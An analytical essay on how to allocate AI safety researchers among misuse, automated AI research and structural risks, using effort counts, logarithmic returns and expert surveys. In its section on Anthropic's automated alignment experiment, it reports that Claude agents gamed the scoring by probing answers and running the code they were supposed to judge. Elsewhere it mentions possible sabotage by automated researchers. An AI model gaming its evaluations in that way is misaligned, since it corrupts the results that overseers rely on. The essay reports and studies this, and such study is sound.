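In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explains why a year of work can be worth much more at one date than at another. People who start early are what Ord calls "nearsighted", and may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do something that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. But some work is more valuable the earlier it happens, such as choosing a direction, recruiting people, and research in which each step depends on the last. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that recruiting could be worth ten times as much.

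That advice assumed that advanced AI was a long way off. In the expert survey Ord cited, the median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. By 2026, Chan and colleagues had tentatively extrapolated from recent trends that AI would complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A student recruited now might still be in training then. Researchers also have a much clearer view of the systems they are dealing with, because AI agents already do some AI research. Both changes favour direct work over recruiting.

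The date of transformative AI is still very uncertain, though. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) recommends planning for a wide range of dates and gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. His forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one and 37% after that. Slow projects can therefore still be worthwhile. One with a 20% chance of finishing too late keeps 80% of its expected value.

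One reader replied that most people should still focus on the early dates, partly because fewer people prepare for them and partly because a world that resembles today's is easier to plan for. Ord agreed in an August 2026 interview with Wiblin that such work is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. The two views are compatible, since a field can have a portfolio even if most of its members each work towards a single date.

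### Who will join without being asked?

Preventing misuse will probably attract more future effort than making automated AI research safe, because attacks have victims and governments already have agencies whose job is to stop attackers. Britain is planning a biosecurity laboratory, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported in August on a roadmap from RAND, a US research institute. AI companies are also contributing. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* mentions OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, a project meant to speed up defensive technology.

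Companies have mixed incentives on research automation. They will keep measuring it, because they need to know how much research AI can do before they decide what to spend on staff and chips. But they have little commercial reason to slow it down. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, give three reasons why AI companies may spend too little on reducing large-scale risks:

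- Competitors that spend less on safety can get ahead.
- It is easier to see that a model has become more useful than that it has become less dangerous.
- A company may keep much of the profit from its AI while bearing a smaller share of the harm from a catastrophe.

They were writing about alignment research, but all three reasons also apply to holding back automated research.

Guest and colleagues also warn that public money for alignment work that makes AI more useful may replace what companies would have spent. A foundation that pays for better ways to catch bugs in AI-written code is probably funding something Anthropic or OpenAI would have bought anyway. This is much less likely if the foundation pays for a way to verify that rival companies have slowed down.

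There are exceptions on both sides. Anthropic delayed a training run and restricted its own use of new models for capabilities research, despite the commercial cost. In the Hugging Face break-in, automated AI agents had a visible victim, and members of Congress have proposed limits on self-improving AI. Visible attacks can also attract effort to the wrong kind of misuse, since a wave of AI-assisted fraud would do little to increase spending on vaccines. And if the first visible biological attack is a pandemic, the effort it attracts will come too late.

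The comparison depends heavily on how fast effort grows. The earlier estimates of effective effort for 2025 were 115 people on research automation and 1,320 on misuse. If both problems have a deadline in mid-2028, and effort on research automation doubles every year while effort on misuse grows by 20%, research automation will receive about 1,270 researcher-years between the start of 2025 and the deadline, and misuse about 5,950. The gap falls from 11-fold to under fivefold. If instead a major attack causes effort on misuse to double every year while effort on research automation grows by 20%, the gap widens to 28-fold. Neither case includes work before 2025, which would add more to the misuse total.

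### How much safety work could AI do?

Future effort includes work by AI. If AI contributed the equivalent of 1,800 researcher-years to the less popular problem in the two-problem example, both would have 2,000 and the tenfold advantage would disappear.

The best-known test of AI as a safety researcher is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Claude agents looked for ways to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers who tuned four existing methods closed 23%. Both models were small and open-weight, and the main task was to judge which chat replies people would prefer.

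The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings on a forum. A separate server scored their attempts. The work cost about $22 per agent-hour, so $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours, roughly the number that 23 people work in a year. However, an hour of an agent's work may not be worth an hour of a person's.

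Crowding affected the agents too. Without separate starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method also worked on new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second-best method made coding worse. When the team tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78. Nobody seems to have tried the best method at full scale, so the failure is weaker evidence against automated research than the summary implies.

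The agents also cheated. Some found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others ran the computer programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the cases they caught and concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

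Anthropic had chosen a problem that suits automation unusually well because it has a single objective score. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Agents proposed training methods that reduced all ten, and the best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

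The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans' best closed 20%. The comparison was unfair to the researchers because they couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, it shows that agents can cheaply supply promising fixes for a failure that someone already knows how to measure.

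### Which research will speed up first?

AI labour helps with safety only if it speeds up safety research at least as much as it speeds up the development of more powerful models. A forecast from January 2026 predicted that most areas of capabilities research would speed up tenfold before safety research did. At that rate, ten years of progress at today's pace would take one year.

The forecast rated ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clearly researchers can tell whether they have succeeded and how much their work depends on computing power. A higher overall score means AI should be able to speed up the area more easily.

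| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 5.9 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.4 |
| AI control | 5.8 | Efficient training and use | 7.1 |
| Interpretability | 5.5 | Producing and selecting data | 6.2 |
| Supervising stronger AI systems | 4.8 | Training after the first stage | 6.2 |
| Alignment theory | 4.0 | Better methods for the first stage | 5.4 |
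| Average | 5.2 | Average | 6.4 |

Capabilities research scores higher mainly because its results are easier to measure. But safety research needs less computing power, which is why the first stage of training scores below three of the safety areas.

The forecast came from about a week of thought, and its author described the model as highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights. The ratings combined the author's judgement with that of three AI chatbots. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.2 points to 0.1. The scores also show only the order, so safety research could be a month or several years behind.

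Anthropic's later experiments support the reasoning about measurement, since agents did very well on safety problems with clear scores. This suggests that people can change the order by making more safety problems measurable. Companies can also change it by using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. The forecast's author suggested doing this for a month. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version, at least if its safety researchers use the model in the meantime.

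### Work that cannot wait for AI

If better AI will soon do a kind of work easily, people who do it now are mostly getting the results sooner. An example is trying the next small change to a training method and checking whether a known failure becomes rarer. In Ord's terms, this research may be so much easier with later tools that it is better to wait.

People need to develop reliable tests of whether automated researchers are trustworthy before handing over most of the research to them, even if AI helps to write the tests. Chen and colleagues consider their own setting comparatively safe because a benchmark decides whether a fix works. Where flawed human judgement is the only check, an automated researcher's mistakes or sabotage could go unnoticed. A company that asks untested agents to work out how to catch these failures has no good way to tell whether they have succeeded.

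Other work takes time that extra labour can't save. AI can draft a law in minutes, but legislators still have to negotiate and pass it, and regulators need staff and legal powers before they can enforce it. Chan and colleagues suggest preparations such as tools to verify agreements that pace AI progress, plans for pausing particular research jobs in data centres, and requirements that AI systems used by governments follow the law. Rulers may be less willing to accept the legal requirements once they have the systems.

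### Does work on research automation reduce the other risks too?

Chan and colleagues argue that faster AI research makes the other dangers arrive sooner. If they are right, slowing the automation of research or making it safer protects against several dangers at once. One of these is war, because an intelligence explosion could turn one country's modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

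The logarithmic model gives a rough idea of how much extra time could help. Suppose 500 people work on defences against engineered pandemics, and the difficulty ranges from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier example. If the danger arrives in ten years, they will have done 5,000 researcher-years of work and have a 67% chance of being ready. If an intelligence explosion brings the danger forward to two years, they will have done 1,000 researcher-years and the chance falls to 50%. They would need five times as many people to make up for the lost time.

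But only some work on research automation would gain any time. Counting how much code AI writes doesn't slow research down unless somebody acts on the result. Better supervision might even speed research up, because companies could then trust their agents with more of it. The upstream argument mainly supports work on limits that companies would follow, such as caps on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Chan and colleagues note that these limits could delay medical cures, and that a government could abuse them by slowing every company except a favoured one.

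Delay is also less useful where defenders can move as fast as attackers. In cybersecurity, AI can find and fix weaknesses as quickly as it can exploit them, although organisations may be slow to install the fixes.

### Defences that take years

The upstream argument works least well on its own in biology, because vaccines take time to test, make and distribute, while a virus spreads by itself. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues (2025) that identified five broad differences between attack and defence in biology, of which four favoured the attacker and one barely favoured the defender.

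According to a 2026 article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, attackers can design and deploy an engineered threat in weeks, while traditional countermeasures can take years. The article cites an experiment in which 16 of 302 AI-designed viruses were viable. Those viruses infect only bacteria, so the result doesn't show that a terrorist group could make a human pandemic in weeks. The claim about countermeasures is easier to accept because the slow steps are familiar.

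Chan and colleagues, who make the upstream argument, acknowledge that models with dangerous biological abilities could arrive before adequate safeguards. This could happen before AI research speeds up much. Anthropic's models were approaching one of the company's limits for biological weapons while people still directed most of its research. If the biological danger comes first, slowing automated research afterwards won't prevent the first attacks, so defences must be ready whether or not that research is slowed.

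The time a defence takes to build therefore matters as much as the number of people working on it. One reader of *Broad timelines* gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. If dangerous biological ability arrives at the same moment, a defence that takes two and a half years to build has a 75% chance of being ready in time if work starts immediately, and a 50% chance if work starts two and a half years later. Work on a chatbot filter that takes a month to build can wait for a warning sign, but work on a vaccine factory has to start before one appears.

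Technology could eventually make biological threats easier to defend against, as Amodei has suggested, and AI might help. This is a reason to leave some design work for later, but not to put off building the factories and stockpiles that future designs will need.

Decisions about biological data are also urgent. Guerra, one of the researchers behind RAND's roadmap, told Axios that much biological data is freely available, and proposed letting only legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Restrictions could slow medical research, so they should cover as little as possible. But once a dataset is public, anyone may have a copy, so the people who fund and collect new data have to decide on access before they release it.

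## Where would the next hundred researchers have done the most good?

In late 2026, another hundred researchers would probably have done more good on research automation or structural risks than on misuse, unless misuse was at least two to five times as important and tractable. That multiple depends mostly on who counts as working on each problem, so a fair comparison has to count researchers by the same rules for all three.

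The unit is again effective effort. A narrow count includes only people who work mainly on the problem, which for misuse means safeguards researchers and government testers. A broad count also gives partial weight to related work, such as alignment research, biosecurity, cyber defence and efforts to prevent milder concentrations of power.

### Work that serves several purposes

A broad count would list some people under two headings. Arb Research, for example, describes safeguards as blocking both jailbreaks, which are a misuse problem, and other harmful model behaviour, which could include sabotage by an automated researcher. The table below divides such work so that nobody is counted twice, using shares that are all guesses.

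| Shared work | People | Research automation | Misuse | Structural risks | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards research | 125 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| General tests of what models can do | 100 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 55 |
| Protecting model weights | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

The figure of 125 safeguards researchers is 250 minus the earlier discount for work on fraud and other lesser harms. The two-to-one split of general tests between research automation and misuse is based on the papers Arb Research lists for 2025, with 13 on whether models can work by themselves and six on biological and chemical weapons.

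Companies don't publish how many people protect model weights, so that number is an assumption. Half of those people are counted as working on misuse, because a thief could also use a stolen model to automate AI research, and an insider could take a copy without safeguards and use it to seize power.

Counting all this work in full under both research automation and misuse would make research automation look only 3.5 times as neglected as misuse in early 2025, instead of about seven times.

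### The three groups in one table

Cells marked (s) start from published counts, which guessed shares and weights then adjust. Cells marked (a) rest mainly on assumptions.

| Group | Narrow, early 2025 | Broad, early 2025 | Narrow, late 2026 | Broad, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 50 (s) | 190 (s) | 100 (a) | 275 (a) |
| Misuse | 193 (s) | 1,360 (s) | 240 (a) | 1,550 (a) |
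| Structural risks | 30 (s) | 140 (a) | 40 (a) | 150 (a) |

The figures for early 2025 are probably a little too high, since many of the underlying counts date from that autumn. The late 2026 figures assume that the narrow group for research automation doubled and that most other groups grew by 25%, about 15 months of growth at the field's usual rate. The figures for platform safety, cyber defence and related work on structural risks stay the same. Britain's new money for biosecurity and AI testing adds nothing to the late 2026 figures, because the government only announced it in October 2026.

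The order is the same in all four columns, with structural risks the most neglected and misuse the least. In early 2025, misuse received about four times as much effort as research automation on the narrow count and seven times as much on the broad one. By late 2026, those ratios had fallen to 2.4 and 5.6.

In the usual argument, research automation includes only specialists, while misuse also includes people in biosecurity and cyber defence. By that count, misuse had 27 times as many people in early 2025 and about 16 times as many in late 2026. The gap disappears if the narrow definition is applied to misuse and the broad one to research automation. There were then 193 people in misuse and 190 in research automation in early 2025, and by late 2026 misuse was the smaller group.

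The ranking of research automation and structural risks is much less certain. The narrow estimate for research automation in 2025 ranged from 30 to 80 people, so the two groups could have been the same size. Most of the broad figure for structural risks comes from assuming that 100,000 people do related work and that one hour in a thousand of it helps. If two hours in a thousand helped, structural risks would have had more effort than research automation in early 2025.

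Spending gives a rough check on the gap between misuse and research automation. Using deliberately high estimates, 80,000 Hours puts investment at about $10 billion for work on catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion for alignment and control. That tenfold gap is a little larger than the broad gap in this report, although alignment covers more than automated research and pandemics can start without AI.

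### What a hundred people would add

The return on the first recruit can be a poor guide to the return on a hundred, because a small field becomes noticeably less neglected as they join. With logarithmic returns, adding 100 people to a group of R does this much good:

V × k × ln((R + 100) / R)

V × k is again importance times tractability. The logarithm is ln 3, or 1.10, for a group of 50 and ln 1.1, or 0.095, for a group of 1,000. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the hundred people do about 11.5 times as much good in the smaller group.

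The first recruit would do 20 times as much good in the small group as in the larger one. By the hundredth, the return in the small group has fallen to a third of its initial level, so a recruit there would do about seven times as much good as in the larger group.

The next hundred researchers would do equal good on either problem if V × k were 11.5 times greater for the problem that already has more researchers. This multiple is the break-even point. If returns fall more slowly, with η = 0.5, the good done is proportional to √(R + 100) − √R, and the break-even point is 3.4.

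At the break-even point of 11.5, sending all hundred people to one group does as much good as sending them all to the other. A funder would do better to send 42 to the small group and 58 to the large one, which achieves about 15% more than sending everyone to either. With logarithmic returns, a split is best whenever the larger problem's V × k is between about 7 and 22 times the other's.

The next table applies the same calculation to the actual estimates. It shows how many times more important and tractable misuse would have to be than research automation for a hundred people to do as much good working on it.

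| How the effort is counted | Early 2025, η = 1 | Early 2025, η = 0.5 | Late 2026, η = 1 | Late 2026, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both narrow | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Both broad | 6.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Research automation narrow, misuse broad | 15.5 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 3.3 |

Someone using the mixed definitions in late 2026 would have chosen misuse only if they thought it was 11 times as important and tractable as automated AI research. With consistent definitions, two to five times would have been enough, or about one and a half to two times if η = 0.5. People who know both subjects well could easily disagree by that much.

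The value of shared work depends on whether its benefits are divided among the problems it addresses. Suppose all three problems are equally important and tractable. On the shares above, using broad counts, another specialist in protecting model weights would do about half as much good in late 2026 as another person on research automation. But the same security measure can stop a terrorist, a rival company and a corrupt insider. If the specialist's work helped with each problem as much as dedicated work would, it would do three times as much good as work on research automation alone. Splitting the specialist's hours among the problems prevents double counting, but it can undervalue this kind of work.

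### Three views about the risks

The best use of the hundred researchers also depends on how important and tractable each problem is. The table below gives the best split in late 2026 for three views on this, assuming logarithmic returns. Each recruit goes to the problem where one more person would do the most good.

| View of importance × tractability | Best split, narrow counts | Best split, broad counts |
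|---|---|---|
| Four times as high for research automation as for each of the others | 92 research automation, 8 structural risks | 100 research automation |
| Four times as high for misuse as for each of the others | 64 misuse, 36 structural risks | 100 structural risks |
| Equal for all three | 80 structural risks, 20 research automation | 100 structural risks |

The first row applies to someone who expects AI research to speed up very fast and thinks people can still make it safer. That row favours research automation no matter how they count the effort.

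The second row is for someone who worries most about biological attacks. With broad counts, none of the hundred researchers would work on them, which seems odd. One reason is that the broad count for misuse includes hundreds of full-time equivalents from cyber defence and platform safety. Without those, misuse has about 920 people, and about 16 of the hundred should join them. If misuse is ten times as important and tractable as each of the other problems, 86 should work on it even with the full broad count.

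A machine learning researcher considering safeguards doesn't compete with vaccine makers for projects, so the narrow count's 64 is a better guide for them than zero.

In the third row, which assumes no knowledge of which problem is more important or tractable, most of the hundred go to structural risks. This result is fragile because it assumes that structural risks are as tractable as the others, and nobody has a convincing plan for gradual disempowerment. If they are half as tractable, the best split is 60 on research automation and 40 on structural risks with narrow counts, or 75 and 25 with broad ones. A group of 40 might also struggle to find useful work for 80 newcomers.

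A funder who can't decide between these views could split the hundred researchers evenly three ways, which is never the best choice but avoids the worst mistakes. With narrow counts, the even split achieves 68% of the best possible result under the first view, 89% under the second and 80% under the third. Sending everyone to research automation achieves 99%, 44% and 54%.

### Do experts favour one group?

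Surveys could show whether the multiples in these examples are realistic. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on a five-point scale. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. At $200,000 per person per year, that money would pay for 25 of the hundred researchers.

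They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 responded. Each person rated only familiar areas, so most scores come from a handful of people. These are some of the areas closest to misuse and to the oversight of automated researchers:

| Research area | Mostly relevant to | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Misuse | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
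| Tests of hacking ability | Misuse | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Misuse | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.2 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | Misuse | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.1 |
| Tests for deception and scheming | Oversight | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | Oversight | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Controlling untrusted models | Oversight | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
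| Stopping models from copying themselves out | Oversight | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |
| Protecting model weights | Both | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |

The best areas in the two groups have almost the same score, while scores within each group differ by a factor of about two. On this evidence, choosing a good project matters at least as much as choosing between misuse and research automation. A hundred researchers working on misuse would probably do more good by testing for dangerous abilities than by trying to make models incapable of harmful tasks.

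Using these products as V × k in the formula would be a mistake. The tractability question asked what *additional* money would achieve, so the ratings should already reflect how crowded each area is, and dividing by headcount would count neglect twice. A rating of 4 also doesn't mean an area is twice as important as one rated 2. The near tie is therefore only weak evidence against a large difference in marginal returns, since a five-point scale might hide a fivefold difference.

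The scores are also imprecise. Only three people rated the weapons tests, and if one of them had rated their importance one point lower, the area would have dropped from second place to fifth. Nine people rated monitoring AI agents, and they mostly agreed. The five who rated the tractability of limiting harmful abilities disagreed widely.

Tests of automated AI research and methods for reducing concentration of power, two of the most relevant areas, received too few ratings to analyse. This could be a sign of neglect, since few respondents seem to have felt able to judge them. But the cut-off was three ratings for each question, and the weapons tests only just met it, so one more response might have been enough to include the tests of automated research.

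MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a larger survey, but it covers risks instead of research. In it, 272 experts judged how much harm 24 risks could cause by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people can revise their answers after seeing what others think. The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The top five therefore include both misuse and structural risks. Research automation isn't a separate category, though it could make dangerous capabilities and competition between developers worse.

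The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments did nothing new about them. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85% or more. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, and $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the three groups.

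MIT also asked what would happen if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and centralisation of power. This suggests that misuse and structural risks are both hard to reduce, but those efforts were far larger than a hundred researchers could make, so we can infer little about what a hundred researchers could do.

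Of 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk in February 2026, 43 wanted more or much more effort to go to preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the group leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected advanced AI soonest leaned towards more. The support for more work on preventing power seizures is consistent with the low number of people working on concentration of power. However, the attendees came from a fairly close community, and some had read memos before the summit arguing for this change.

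Respondents could choose up to three types of work that deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, and far more picked advocacy and policy. The next hundred people might therefore have done more good as policy specialists than as researchers.

### Skills, other funders and learning

The calculation treats the hundred researchers as interchangeable, but their skills differ. On the narrow counts for late 2026, the next person would do 2.5 times as much good on structural risks as on research automation if the two problems are equally important and tractable. A machine learning engineer who would be three times as productive on research automation as on structural risks would still do more good there. A constitutional lawyer would probably be more productive on structural risks.

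The answer also depends on how experienced the hundred researchers are. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, so finding a hundred capable beginners would be easy. Finding people who can lead a new team is harder, and without them a small field might not be able to use the beginners.

Other funders may also respond. If a donor pays for a hundred safeguards researchers, 60 of whom companies would have hired anyway, the net gain is 40 people. With narrow counts, this cuts the benefit by more than half, although the companies might spend what they save on something else useful.

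Funders could also all follow the same advice. Suppose five of them independently read that structural risks are the most neglected, and each funds a hundred people to work on them. The number of people working on structural risks grows from 40 to 540, and the last hundred add less than a third of what they would have added to research automation. Funders can avoid this by sharing their plans.

Finally, early work can show whether a problem is tractable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that structural risks are as tractable as research automation and a 50% chance that they are completely intractable, and the two problems are otherwise equally important. A funder who must place all hundred people at once should send 60 to research automation and 40 to structural risks. But if ten people could first find out whether structural risks are tractable, the funder could place the other 90 accordingly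 and expect to do about 18% more good, not counting what is lost to the delay. Ten people might not be able to answer that question, but sending ten is a much smaller commitment than sending 40.
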